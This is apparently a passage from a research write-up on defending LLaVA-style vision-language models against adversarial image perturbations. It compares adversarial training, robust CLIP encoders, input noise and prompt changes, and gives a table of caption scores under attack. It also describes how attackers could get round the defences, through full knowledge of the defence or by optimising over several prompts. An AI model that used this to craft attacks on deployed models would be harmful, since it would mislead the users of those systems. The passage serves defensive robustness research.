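Adversarial training on a language model attached to ordinary CLIP lowered its performance on both clean and attacked images. In tests by Malik and colleagues, the average clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and clean question accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%. Under attack at 4/255, the caption score fell from 9.6 to 3.3 and question accuracy from 14.0% to 8.4%. The ensemble attack at 8/255 reduced accuracy to zero. Wang and colleagues, whom Malik and colleagues appear to cite as concurrent work, tried the same training and describe the result as "a completely crashed model".

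The structure of LLaVA explains much of this, because the language model $D$ receives only the question and the vectors from the encoder and projector $h$. If an attack gives a photograph of a dog the same vectors as a clean photograph of a cat, $D$ must respond to "What animal is this?" the same way for both. Training on both photographs rewards "dog" for the first and "cat" for the second, so $D$ can at best divide the probability between the two answers, which makes it less accurate on clean cats.

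Training on $D$ cannot recover a difference that $h$ has erased, unless the text supplies it. The language model could still learn to ignore the image and guess from the question, which would keep its accuracy at the text-only baseline. It evidently did not learn this, since 8.4% is well below what guessing should achieve. One possible reason is that training used three-step attacks, while the test used 100-step attacks. The weaker training attacks may have left enough information in the image for the model to keep relying on it.

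An attack moves the image vectors much less with a robust encoder than with ordinary CLIP. The cosine similarity between the projected vectors of the clean and attacked images was about 0.95 for the adversarially trained model with AdvXLCLIP-L and 0.53 for the model with ordinary CLIP. The language model can learn to tolerate the smaller shift because the vectors keep most of the image's content.

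### Random changes to the image or the prompt

Malik and colleagues also looked for defenses that need less computation and keep LLaVA's ordinary CLIP encoder, comparing random changes to the image with changes to the prompt. Adding uniform or Gaussian noise to the attacked image raised near-zero scores to levels comparable with those of robust models, while clean scores hardly changed. The noise increased the similarity between attacked and clean vectors from 0.53 to 0.71. The same amount of noise also moved attacked vectors much further than clean ones, apparently because a finely tuned perturbation depends on exact pixel values, unlike the ordinary content of a photograph.

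Most of the benefit of noise remained when the attacker optimised each image over many noisy copies. However, Malik and colleagues state that the benefit doesn't extend to attackers with full knowledge of the defence, so they recommend noise only against attackers who don't know what happens to the image before the model receives it.

Changing the prompt did almost nothing for ordinary CLIP. *Robust-LLaVA* repeated the prompt experiments of Bhagwatkar and colleagues with the ensemble attack at 8/255, and these are the COCO caption scores:

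| Text before the instruction | CLIP | Sim-CLIP | AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 16.0 | 46.6 |
| Image could be perturbed | 3.1 | 20.9 | 54.5 |
| Image is perturbed | 3.1 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Random string | 2.6 | 16.9 | 51.8 |
| Random sentence | 3.1 | 22.8 | 58.2 |

A random string restored most of an ordinary LLaVA's caption score in the original experiment, but raised it by only 0.6 under this stronger attack. The earlier recovery therefore depended on the attack being weaker. PDA's lead over FARE was also measured under a weak attack and may not hold under a stronger one.

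Noise can work where a new prompt fails because it changes the encoder's input, which can move the image vectors back towards their clean positions.

With AdvXL-G, changing the prompt did help. A meaningless sentence in the prompt added 11.6 CIDEr points, more than either warning did, while adversarial training of the language model added only three points on COCO with a different robust encoder. Some of the remaining damage to a robust model is apparently specific to the prompt used in the attack. An attacker could probably remove much of this benefit by optimising the image over several prompts, whereas the gains from adversarial training were measured under attacks that already had full access to the trained model.
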